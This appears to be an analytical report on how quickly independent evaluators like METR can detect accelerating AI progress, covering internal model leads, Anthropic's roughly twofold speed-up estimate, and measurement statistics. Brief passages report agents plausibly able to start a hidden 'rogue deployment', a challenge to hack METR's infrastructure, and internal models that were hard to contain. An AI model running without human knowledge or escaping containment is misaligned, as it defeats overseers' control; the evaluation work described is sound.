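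| Model | Earliest evidence of internal use | Release | Minimum internal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside testers had six months with it | March 2023 | about 6 months |
| GPT-4.5 | METR received it a week before release | February 2025 | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR tested it for at least ten days | 19 November 2025 | 10 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff survey in March | 7 April 2026 | 7 days |
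| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR had access for ten business days | about 1 September 2026 | 14 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR had access for ten business days | 22 September 2026 | 14 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR finished its observations on 23 September | 9 November 2026 | 47 days |

The true leads are probably longer. If Anthropic ran its survey at the start of March, the minimum for Mythos Preview would be 37 days instead of 7. METR must also have started testing Mythos 5.2 before 23 September, and if it started ten business days before then, that lead would be about two months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best horizon grows by 35% in 47 days and by almost half in two months.

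These dates can't show whether leads are getting longer, because they depend on when each company let outsiders in.

### Internal models at four companies

For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

METR drew on four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It found that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, such as finding security flaws or making code run faster, if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability to start a small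 "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to hide a large one from an active investigation.

One of the benchmarks was MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could already complete some versions that would take people weeks, which seems far beyond any time horizon on METR's chart. But the agent can keep comparing its output with the original program's, and few tasks give such clear feedback, so the result does not mean that internal models were weeks ahead of public ones.

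Time horizons allow a closer comparison. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the Frontier Risk Report put the best public models at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. Mythos Preview was still internal in March, when METR tested an early version:

| | Best public models, March 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | Difference at a 3.6-month doubling time |
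|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 12 hours | about 17.4 hours | about 2 months |
| 80% horizon | about 1.5 hours | about 3.1 hours | nearly 4 months |

The second comparison is probably better, because METR's suite has few tasks long enough to measure a 50% horizon of 17 hours precisely. Both differences are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. They suggest that in March the best internal model was a few months of progress ahead of the public frontier, and perhaps more if another company had a stronger model.

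METR published the report on 19 May, six weeks after Anthropic released Mythos Preview, so it gave readers no advance notice of that model. Its advantage over the chart is that it could also cover models that companies never released.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A snapshot of internal models shows how far ahead they are but not whether they are improving faster. METR examined that question in its eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. It interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, measures of training progress, the amount of computing power used for training, staff numbers, employee surveys and forecasts for a future model.

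METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Brinsa adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself for this project. (It tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 in a separate evaluation.) METR therefore did its own analysis and drew its own conclusions, but it used Anthropic's benchmark scores.

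Most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple had been 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports some disagreements within the team.

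The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method that can also compare students who sat different exams. In a standard form of the method, the expected score p of a model on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a (C − B)))

where C is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The fitting procedure estimates all three from the recorded scores. The formula closely resembles METR's time-horizon curve, but it replaces the human time for a task with a difficulty inferred from how models perform.

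This removes the need to time people. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark either, because two models tested on different benchmarks can be linked through others tested on both sets. However, a point on the index has no meaning in hours, and the index still needs some benchmarks hard enough to separate the best models. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Anthropic also includes internal benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

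Bot Mutiny gives several estimates of the speed-up:

| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not be surprising) |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI under alternative analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4× |

The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it accounts for scatter in the scores but not for uncertainty about how to do the analysis. The low end of the third row shows almost no acceleration. The AECI data are therefore decent evidence that Anthropic has sped up and weaker evidence that its pace has doubled. METR's overall judgment also relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

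METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own series would be the better guide. The figure would also be lower if the other companies had sped up less.

The choice of baseline also matters, because normal progress looks fast after an unusually slow period. METR lists this as one way it could be wrong. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best public scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline begins, so the industry was already moving fast by older standards during the baseline period.

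If the index starts rising twice as fast, the time-horizon doubling time won't necessarily halve. In its comparison, Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons in 2024, but it was only 40% and came about six months after the index's.

Two details of the process affect how much weight the assessment deserves. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, which METR disclosed, and a colleague reviewed that person's work at METR's request. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect wishful reading of the data.

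### One step or a faster trend?

Mowshowitz argues that internal models rule out a simple story that public models alone could support, in which Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace.

The data available in April 2026 left the question open. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the index scores that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview and earlier models. If the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If the trend changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a single point. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Anthropic might be starting an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

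Invented scores show why waiting helps. Suppose an index normally gains 15 points a year. In one case it jumps by an extra 7.5 points in April and then resumes its old pace. In the other its pace doubles from the previous October:

| Date | Old trend | One step in April | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| October 2026 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |

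The two cases look identical in April. Only measurements of later models can distinguish them, and companies have not yet released the newest of those models.

The public models released after Mythos Preview mostly fit a one-time jump in capability. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* noted that Claude Opus 4.7 continued Anthropic's old linear trend, and suggested that Mythos had gained from its greater size. This is weaker evidence for a one-time jump than it seems, because a smaller model can be on the old trend while the company's best model is well above it.

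Epoch's public scores allow a rough check on the pace of progress across all companies. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That is 12 points in nine and a half months, or about 15 a year, which is close to Anthropic's pace before Mythos. The comparison uses only two models, scored on slightly different scales, so it can't rule out a moderate speed-up. But it suggests that someone watching only public releases had little reason to believe the pace of progress had doubled.

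The internal scores change this picture less than Mowshowitz implies. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9, so most of the measured acceleration was already present without them. The new models matter because they come after Mythos Preview and are further above the old trend, which we would expect from a faster trend but not from a single jump.

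How METR dated these models also affects the result. Brinsa explains that METR dated unreleased models from when they became available to most of Anthropic's employees. This is fair if METR dated the released models the same way. If it used their public release dates instead, the newest points would be too far to the left and the recent trend too steep. With a two-month lead, for example, a year's progress would appear to take ten months, and a true 1.6-fold speed-up would look like 1.9-fold. This mismatch could explain some, but not all, of the acceleration.

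Continuing acceleration at Anthropic is therefore more likely than a single jump. The evidence for this is mainly scores for models that outsiders cannot test.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) is not the cause, but there are other possible explanations, such as better ideas from people. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's view that human research, not AI, produced the gains in Mythos Preview.

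If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the original. AI has therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms, and AI research mainly improves the second. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

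2 + (growth rate of training compute) / (old growth rate of efficiency)

The factor is 2.5 if compute grows half as fast as efficiency, and 3 if they grow equally fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the boost to labor must be the square of the boost to algorithms, which gives 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as progress continues, so Cotra settles on roughly 10.

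Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12, which fits, but self-reports are poor evidence. In the March survey, the median employee put the boost from Mythos Preview at 4, and Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey used in Anthropic's February risk report and criticized its sample size, questions and framing, noting that such surveys rarely produce calibrated answers. Cotra's estimate is best read as a consequence of METR's result, not as separate support for it.

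### Why did Anthropic give a lower estimate in September?

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, stated that Anthropic's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Mowshowitz cites the same card's estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. Six weeks later, METR estimated that the speed-up was about twofold.

Deeper access explains why METR could report a doubling, but not why Anthropic hadn't, since Anthropic already had the data it showed METR. The company's private figures were also close to METR's. From numbers in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the wording in the public version.

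Newer models account for the rise in the AECI estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and another rise of that size would take it past 2.

The definition probably matters most. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in July, according to Cotra, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
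- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

METR's findings arguably meet both conditions, and Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But the wording in the Opus 5.5 card can also describe a stricter test, in which AI's own contribution has to double the pace and keep it there. METR's central guesses imply that AI contributed a factor of about 1.7, which is too low. The word "sustained" makes the stricter test even harder to meet, because METR's comparison period starts in late 2025, when other factors were probably more important.

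So Anthropic's statement in September and METR's in November can both be true. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's would have gotten the wrong impression, because an acceleration just short of a threshold matters almost as much as one just past it. METR had made a related objection in its review of the February risk report, that Anthropic's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. By early November Anthropic had moved closer to METR's view. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

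### Google DeepMind's contrary evidence

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) relays the lab's finding that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

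Google DeepMind's figures are useful evidence because they also come from inside a company. They show that an internal index does not necessarily show an acceleration that is not visible in public models. However, the figures are the company's own, and they do not refute METR's result, which concerned only Anthropic.

A company can write most of its code with AI without speeding up its research much. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time spent on a research project. If AI made coding instantaneous, the project would still take 70% as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. Anthropic may have automated more of the non-coding work, but Google DeepMind's report gives a reason to doubt that heavy use of AI is enough by itself to speed up research substantially.

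Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view a few weeks later. In an interview reported by The News International (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements are compatible if research is getting harder, because AI could then contribute a great deal while only keeping progress at its old pace. The lab's view may also have changed, or his remarks may have been less careful than the October report.

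If Google DeepMind's assessment of itself is right, the industry as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic has. METR's chart tracks the best public models from any company, so it would fully reflect an acceleration at Anthropic only if Anthropic's models were public and ahead of other companies' models.

### Models that companies may never release

Companies may soon stop selling their best models. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

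Debate among employees does not establish company policy. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Slower releases would lengthen the internal lead and make public progress look slower than internal progress. If companies never released their best models, the chart's public line could flatten while those models went on speeding up research inside the companies. Readers might conclude from this that AI progress had stalled. METR could not correct this on the chart even with unlimited access, because it adds models only once they are public.

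## How long would the series take to show a change of pace?

If the doubling time suddenly halved, METR's series would probably take most of a year to show it clearly. Most of that delay would come from measurement error, and only about a month from late publication. These are illustrative calculations, not figures from METR. They assume that the task suite can still measure the best models, which it could not do for much of 2026.

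### What a delay hides

Suppose the best horizon doubles every D days and the newest published value is L days old. The published value is then too low by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. The table gives the factor for that pace and for one twice as fast:

| Delay | Where the delay comes from | Factor if D is 110 days | Factor if D is 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
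| 25 days | Median publication lag | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 55 days | Publication lag for GPT-5.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 85 days | Median lag plus an assumed internal lead of two months | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 196 days | Gap in METR's chart in 2026 | 3.4 | 11.8 |

The same delay causes a larger error after an acceleration. A chart that is 196 days out of date is wrong by a factor of 3.4 at the slower pace and nearly 12 at the faster one.

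A constant publication delay means a change of pace shows up later, but it does not bias the final slope. If the pace changes on 1 March and every time horizon is published 55 days after the model's release, the first affected value appears on 25 April at the earliest. From then on, the published values rise at the new rate.

A growing delay makes recent progress look slower than it is. METR's average publication lag rose from 16 days to 39 between two groups of models released about 230 days apart, so the lag grew by roughly one day every ten days. Someone who noted each new record on the day METR published it would have seen a doubling time about 10% too long. METR's chart avoids this error because it plots models by release date. It can't correct for a growing gap between internal use and release, because companies rarely reveal when their staff first used a model.

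### One model against the old trend

Readers also have to distinguish a faster trend from a lucky measurement. If the doubling time falls from D₀ to D₁, then after t months the new trend is above the old one by

t (1/D₁ − 1/D₀) doublings

If the doubling time halves from 4.3 months to 2.15, the best model's time horizon moves ahead of the old trend by 0.23 doublings a month. After 4.3 months, it is twice what the old trend predicts.

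The uncertainty in a single measurement can be larger than this gap. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.64 doublings. If the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so one standard error is about 0.93 doublings. By a common convention, a result counts as a real difference only if it is at least two standard errors from the expected value, which here is about 1.86 doublings. The gap takes eight months to reach that size.

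Opus 4.6 was near the limit of the suite, and many measurements are better. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes intervals that often extend a factor of 2 in each direction, which implies a standard error of about 0.51 doublings. The wait also depends on the size of the speed-up:

| New pace relative to old | Wait with a standard error of 0.93 | Wait with a standard error of 0.51 |
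|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 27 months | 15 months |
| 1.5 times | 16 months | 9 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 4.4 months |
| 3 times | 4 months | 2.2 months |

Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic as a factor of 1.3 to 3. Time horizons need not speed up by the same factor as the company's overall progress, but the range shows how much the time needed to detect a change can vary. At a factor of 1.3, more than two years would pass before a single noisy measurement could reveal the change.

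Even these waits are optimistic. After eight months, the true gap equals two standard errors, so the measured gap has only an even chance of being at least that large. It takes about 11 months to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is also lopsided. Its lower end is 1.2 doublings below the estimate of 12 hours, and its upper end is almost 2.5 doublings above it. With such data, readers can confirm an acceleration sooner than they can rule one out. Showing that a model is above the old trend depends on the lower end and takes only about five months, while showing that progress has not sped up depends on the upper end and takes more than ten.

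Chance will also produce false alarms. About one in 44 on-trend models will score more than two standard errors too high. If ten such models are measured in a year and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in five.

### Why more models help less than they should

Several new models can reveal a change sooner than one can. Suppose an evaluator knows the old trend exactly and fits a new line to every model released since the change. Later models count for more because the two trends are further apart by then. If m frontier models come out each month, the gap grows by g doublings a month and each measurement has a standard error of s, the new line differs from the old one by two standard errors after about

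T = (12 s² / (m g²))^(1/3) months

If the doubling time halved from 4.3 months and the standard error were 0.93, the series would take about 7.3 months to show the change with one model every two months, 5.8 months with one a month and 4.6 months with two a month. The wait is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of models per month, so halving it takes eight times as many models per month.

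The 2024 speed-up is a rough check on these formulas. Epoch AI found that METR's horizons began growing about 40% faster around October 2024. With the old doubling time of 6.8 months and a standard error of 0.51, it should take about 10 months to detect that change with one model a month, or 17 with a single model. In August 2025, after 10 months, ryan_greenblatt thought progress was perhaps 50% faster but was cautious about the data. *METR Time Horizons* treated the faster trend as confirmed in January 2026, after about 15 months.

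The formula for several models assumes that their errors are independent, but the errors in METR's measurements are not. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, and it tests all models on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI, every model will score too high.

Errors shared by two models' measurements matter less when comparing the models, because an error that raises both horizons by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), a critique of METR's chart, objected that the intervals for GPT-4 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Sonnet was obviously more capable. In the discussion of that critique, LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that differences between models are generally significant because the uncertainty comes largely from the task suite.

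Averaging several models does not remove a shared error, however. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, the standard error of an average over n models is

s √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With five models and independent errors, the standard error falls to 45% of s. If the errors have an assumed correlation of 0.7, it falls only to 87% of s, so five models are barely more informative than one.

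Detecting acceleration is harder than ranking two models because it requires comparing recent growth with earlier growth. A 2024 model's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take people minutes, while a 2026 model's depends mostly on tasks that take hours. An unusual set of long tasks could therefore raise the estimates for all the recent models and leave the older ones almost unchanged, which would look like acceleration.

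### Was the jump in February 2026 real?

Opus 4.6 shows how easily one result can suggest a change of pace. Anthropic released it 73 days after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, its expected horizon was about 7.4 hours, but the measured figure was 12. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought the result had done a lot to create the impression that AI progress was accelerating, but that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. Going from 8 to 20 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or more than five months of progress.

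METR then recalculated the horizon using only its private tasks. For most models this changed the result by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly on the old trend.

Most of the difference came from the suite's five public tasks from RE-Bench, a machine-learning research benchmark. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR believes the scores are legitimate, so the lower figure is not necessarily the better one. But whether Opus 4.6 was far above the trend depended on a handful of tasks.

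The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR counted every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's record improved, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless mistakes make it shallower. This raises the estimated horizon for models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Giving every model the same slope reduces this problem. METR found that this method predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than its usual one, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 8.4 hours.

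Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest times in noisy data tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR has recorded. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to data with no noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Because the bias mainly affects the newest models, it steepens the end of the trend, as an acceleration would.

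METR is very unsure how large this correction is, and for frontier models it can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. The corrections also overlap, so adding them together would count some of the same effect twice. Still, reasonable changes to the analysis mostly lower the newest 50% horizons, which makes February's jump weaker evidence of acceleration than it first appeared.

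The 80% horizon supports the same reading. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noted that Opus 4.6 was close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on that chart. The 80% horizon depends more on tasks of an hour or two, which are more numerous, so a real acceleration should appear there too. It is an imperfect substitute, because METR found that using other reasonable curves could raise it by up to 100% for recent models.

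### Is the trend itself reliable?

The overall trend is more reliable, since the doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's robustness check. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, which would lengthen the eight-month wait to about nine. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3 without changing the slope.

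The last few models have limited influence on a trend fitted to several years of data. The overall doubling time can therefore stay stable even when the latest measurements show a misleading jump, and it is also slow to reflect a real change. A doubling time fitted only to recent models responds faster but is much more vulnerable to the errors that inflated the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6.

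ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If METR did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are and the best models' measured horizons would be too low, which could hide an acceleration. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, allowing that a longer task is not always harder. This substantially changed the horizons of six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, but barely affected the strongest models. After rescaling, their ability estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its conversion into hours is wrong. A change of slope on the chart would then usually reflect a change in the pace of improvement.

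Even good measurements of past models leave the direction of the trend uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable trend models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted almost equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts were very different. When a steady trend and a faster one both fit, a forecaster's choice between them depends largely on assumptions made before looking at the data.

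### The suite ceiling

Waiting for more models reduces the uncertainty from noise, but it does not help once the best models can solve most of the suite's longest tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, only about five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to Cotra, 19 tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. So in February 2026, weeks after METR had enlarged the suite, it had few tasks left that could measure further progress.

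Easy tasks can't make up for the missing hard ones. According to the critique of METR's chart, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, so its 98% success rate on 82 tasks of under four minutes added almost no information about its horizon. The critique predicted that METR would find Claude Mythos Preview significantly better than Opus 4.5 but would be unable to show that it was better than Opus 4.6. The published intervals support the prediction about Opus 4.6, because the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

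An illustration starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours shows how the ceiling hides acceleration. In one case the old doubling time of 4.3 months continues, and in the other it halves on the day of the model's release:

| Date | Best horizon, old pace | Best horizon, doubled pace | Result from the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 7 April 2026 | 17 hours | 23 hours | At least 16 hours |
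| 3 September 2026 | 37 hours | 111 hours | At least 16 hours |

By September, the horizon under acceleration is three times the horizon on the old trend, but the reported result is the same. Even on the old trend, the best horizon would have passed 16 hours at about the end of March. From then until METR introduced longer tasks in November, its suite could not have reliably distinguished steady progress from acceleration, even if METR had measured every model on launch day.

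In the meantime, a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview system card* worked out that another participant's conversion of benchmark scores implied a 5.7-fold jump in time horizon over Opus 4.6 in 61 days, or a doubling time of 24 days. The participant who made the conversion did not trust it, because the benchmark was close to its ceiling. The jump would have put Mythos Preview at about 68 hours, above METR's upper limit of 55 hours. But that limit was unreliable, so METR's result was poor evidence against even such an extreme claim.

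The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called for much longer ones, which are slow and expensive to make. Lee reports that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt one. The attempt would take four weeks of full-time work, during which the best horizon would grow by about a fifth at a 110-day doubling time.

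New tasks can also become obsolete before they are ready. LawrenceC said that models had apparently partly saturated MirrorCode while METR and Epoch AI were still developing it. MirrorCode also turned out to be less representative of the tasks already in METR's suite.

### What the longer tasks of November 2026 changed

The longer tasks in the update by Kinniment and colleagues let METR estimate time horizons above 16 hours. METR could now put GPT-6 Astra's at about one working week instead of giving only a minimum.

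GPT-6 Astra's horizon allows a rough test for acceleration. The horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released 210 days later, which implies a doubling time of about four months. The old trend would have given 37 hours, and a pace twice as fast would have given 111. The result therefore fits steady growth much better than a doubled pace since February.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it uses two models and two task suites. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 7 hours 11 minutes, as the private tasks suggest, the implied doubling time is only 2.8 months. An error in the starting point can make steady growth look like a large speed-up.

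The new suite also replaces some of the old uncertainty with uncertainty about human times, most of which are estimates, as Faisal notes. When METR analyzed the previous suite, it found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The same analysis implies a range of about a factor of 1.7 for the average of four successful human attempts.

Random errors in estimates of task length partly cancel out across many tasks, but a consistent tendency to overestimate the length of long tasks does not. That tendency would raise only the newest models' horizons, because older models' horizons depend on shorter tasks, and the increase would look like acceleration.

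Nguyen and Fithian raise a deeper problem with extending the suite. The time a task takes humans has so far been a good guide to its difficulty for AI over most of the range, but this may not hold beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 40 and 80 hours are about equally hard for AI, models will move quickly from one to the other and progress will appear to speed up. If difficulty rises unusually steeply, a real speed-up could look like steady growth. METR can check for this by comparing how models perform on tasks of different lengths, but it needs several models in the new range.

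### Which delay is largest?

The ranking below assumes that the doubling time suddenly halves from 4.3 months, first in models inside the companies. It also assumes a standard error of 0.93 doublings, independent errors, and a constant lag and lead.

| Rank | Source of delay | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suite ceiling | No limit while it lasts; nearly 8 months in 2026 | From the end of March, when the old trend reached 16 hours, to 20 November |
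| 2 | Measurement error | 8 months with one model, or 6 with one a month | Calculation |
| 3 | Internal lead | 2 months | Assumption based on Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 4 | Publication lag | 1 month | Observed median of 25 days, or 36 with missing models |

If the suite has enough hard tasks and the evidence comes from a single model, the other three delays add up to about 11 months. Over that time, the best horizon inside the companies would grow about 35-fold, instead of sixfold at the old pace. Publishing every horizon on launch day would shorten the total delay by only about one month, while reducing the standard error from 0.93 doublings to 0.51 would shorten it by more than three and a half.

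The order of the first two depends on how quickly METR can replace tasks that have become too easy. Internal lead would rank above measurement error if companies kept their best models to themselves for most of a year. If they never released those models, the public series might not show the change at all.

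## What would make independent measurement more timely?

The larger delays in independent measurement come from noisy measurements and from task suites that run out of hard tasks, and better access to models does little to reduce either. Most proposals for faster measurement are meant to shorten the internal lead or the publication lag, which are smaller delays. Earlier access and firmer publication dates could still get results to readers a few months sooner.

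### Assessing companies on a calendar

METR wants to examine each company at regular intervals instead of testing one model at its launch. METR's *Updates* page lists a January 2025 essay on why testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. In November 2025, METR planned to assess each company as a whole, using capability tests of its most advanced models, evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation, and information requested from the company. After trying this with four companies in early 2026, METR called it "much more promising" for assessing misalignment risk than judging a single model at its public release.

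Testing on a fixed schedule, such as every March, can shorten the time that models are in internal use before they are independently measured, because the assessment covers whatever models staff are using, including ones the company may never release. It also means the company doesn't have to delay a launch for the test, so it has less reason to keep the access window short.

How much time this saves depends on how often the assessments happen and how quickly the evaluator publishes. Suppose that staff start using a new model on a random day, and that each assessment covers every model in internal use on its closing date. The average wait for a published result is half the interval between assessments plus the time needed to publish:

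| Interval between assessments | Time from closing date to publication | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 days | 22 days | 37 days |
| 90 days | 7 days | 52 days | 97 days |
| 90 days | 64 days | 109 days | 154 days |
| 180 days | 64 days | 154 days | 244 days |

METR took 64 days to publish after its four-company study and 7 days after its investigation at Anthropic. When a model is measured at launch, the result appears about 85 days after the model's first internal use, assuming two months of internal use before launch and the median delay in publication. A quarterly assessment that takes 64 days to publish would be slower on average than the present system when that system works normally. However, it would limit the longest wait, which can be long under the present system. In 2026, METR's chart went 196 days without a new model.

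METR lists two exercises, one from February to March 2026 and another from August to October, but they do not yet form a regular series. The first covered four companies and the second only Anthropic, and METR asked different questions in each, so readers can't compare the results directly. METR now offers developers a standard proposal, with guidance on how to analyze alignment, control of internal agents, and the acceleration of AI research. If several companies accept it, later rounds should be easier to compare.

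The main requirement is staff time. The Anthropic investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would occupy about ten people almost continuously, and METR's website lists only about two dozen technical staff outside its leadership.

Replacing launch measurements with quarterly ones would also leave fewer points on the chart. With a standard error of 0.93 doublings, readers would need about 8.3 months to detect that the doubling time had halved if the evaluator measured one frontier model a quarter, compared with 5.8 months if it measured one a month. Scheduled measurements would therefore work better as an addition to launch measurements than as a replacement.

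A company that knows the closing date could also wait until the next day to give staff its new model. Evaluators can make such a delay less useful by asking at each round which models staff have used and when they first used each one. Those dates would be valuable in themselves, because outsiders currently have only rough minimums for the internal lead.

### Standing access inside a company

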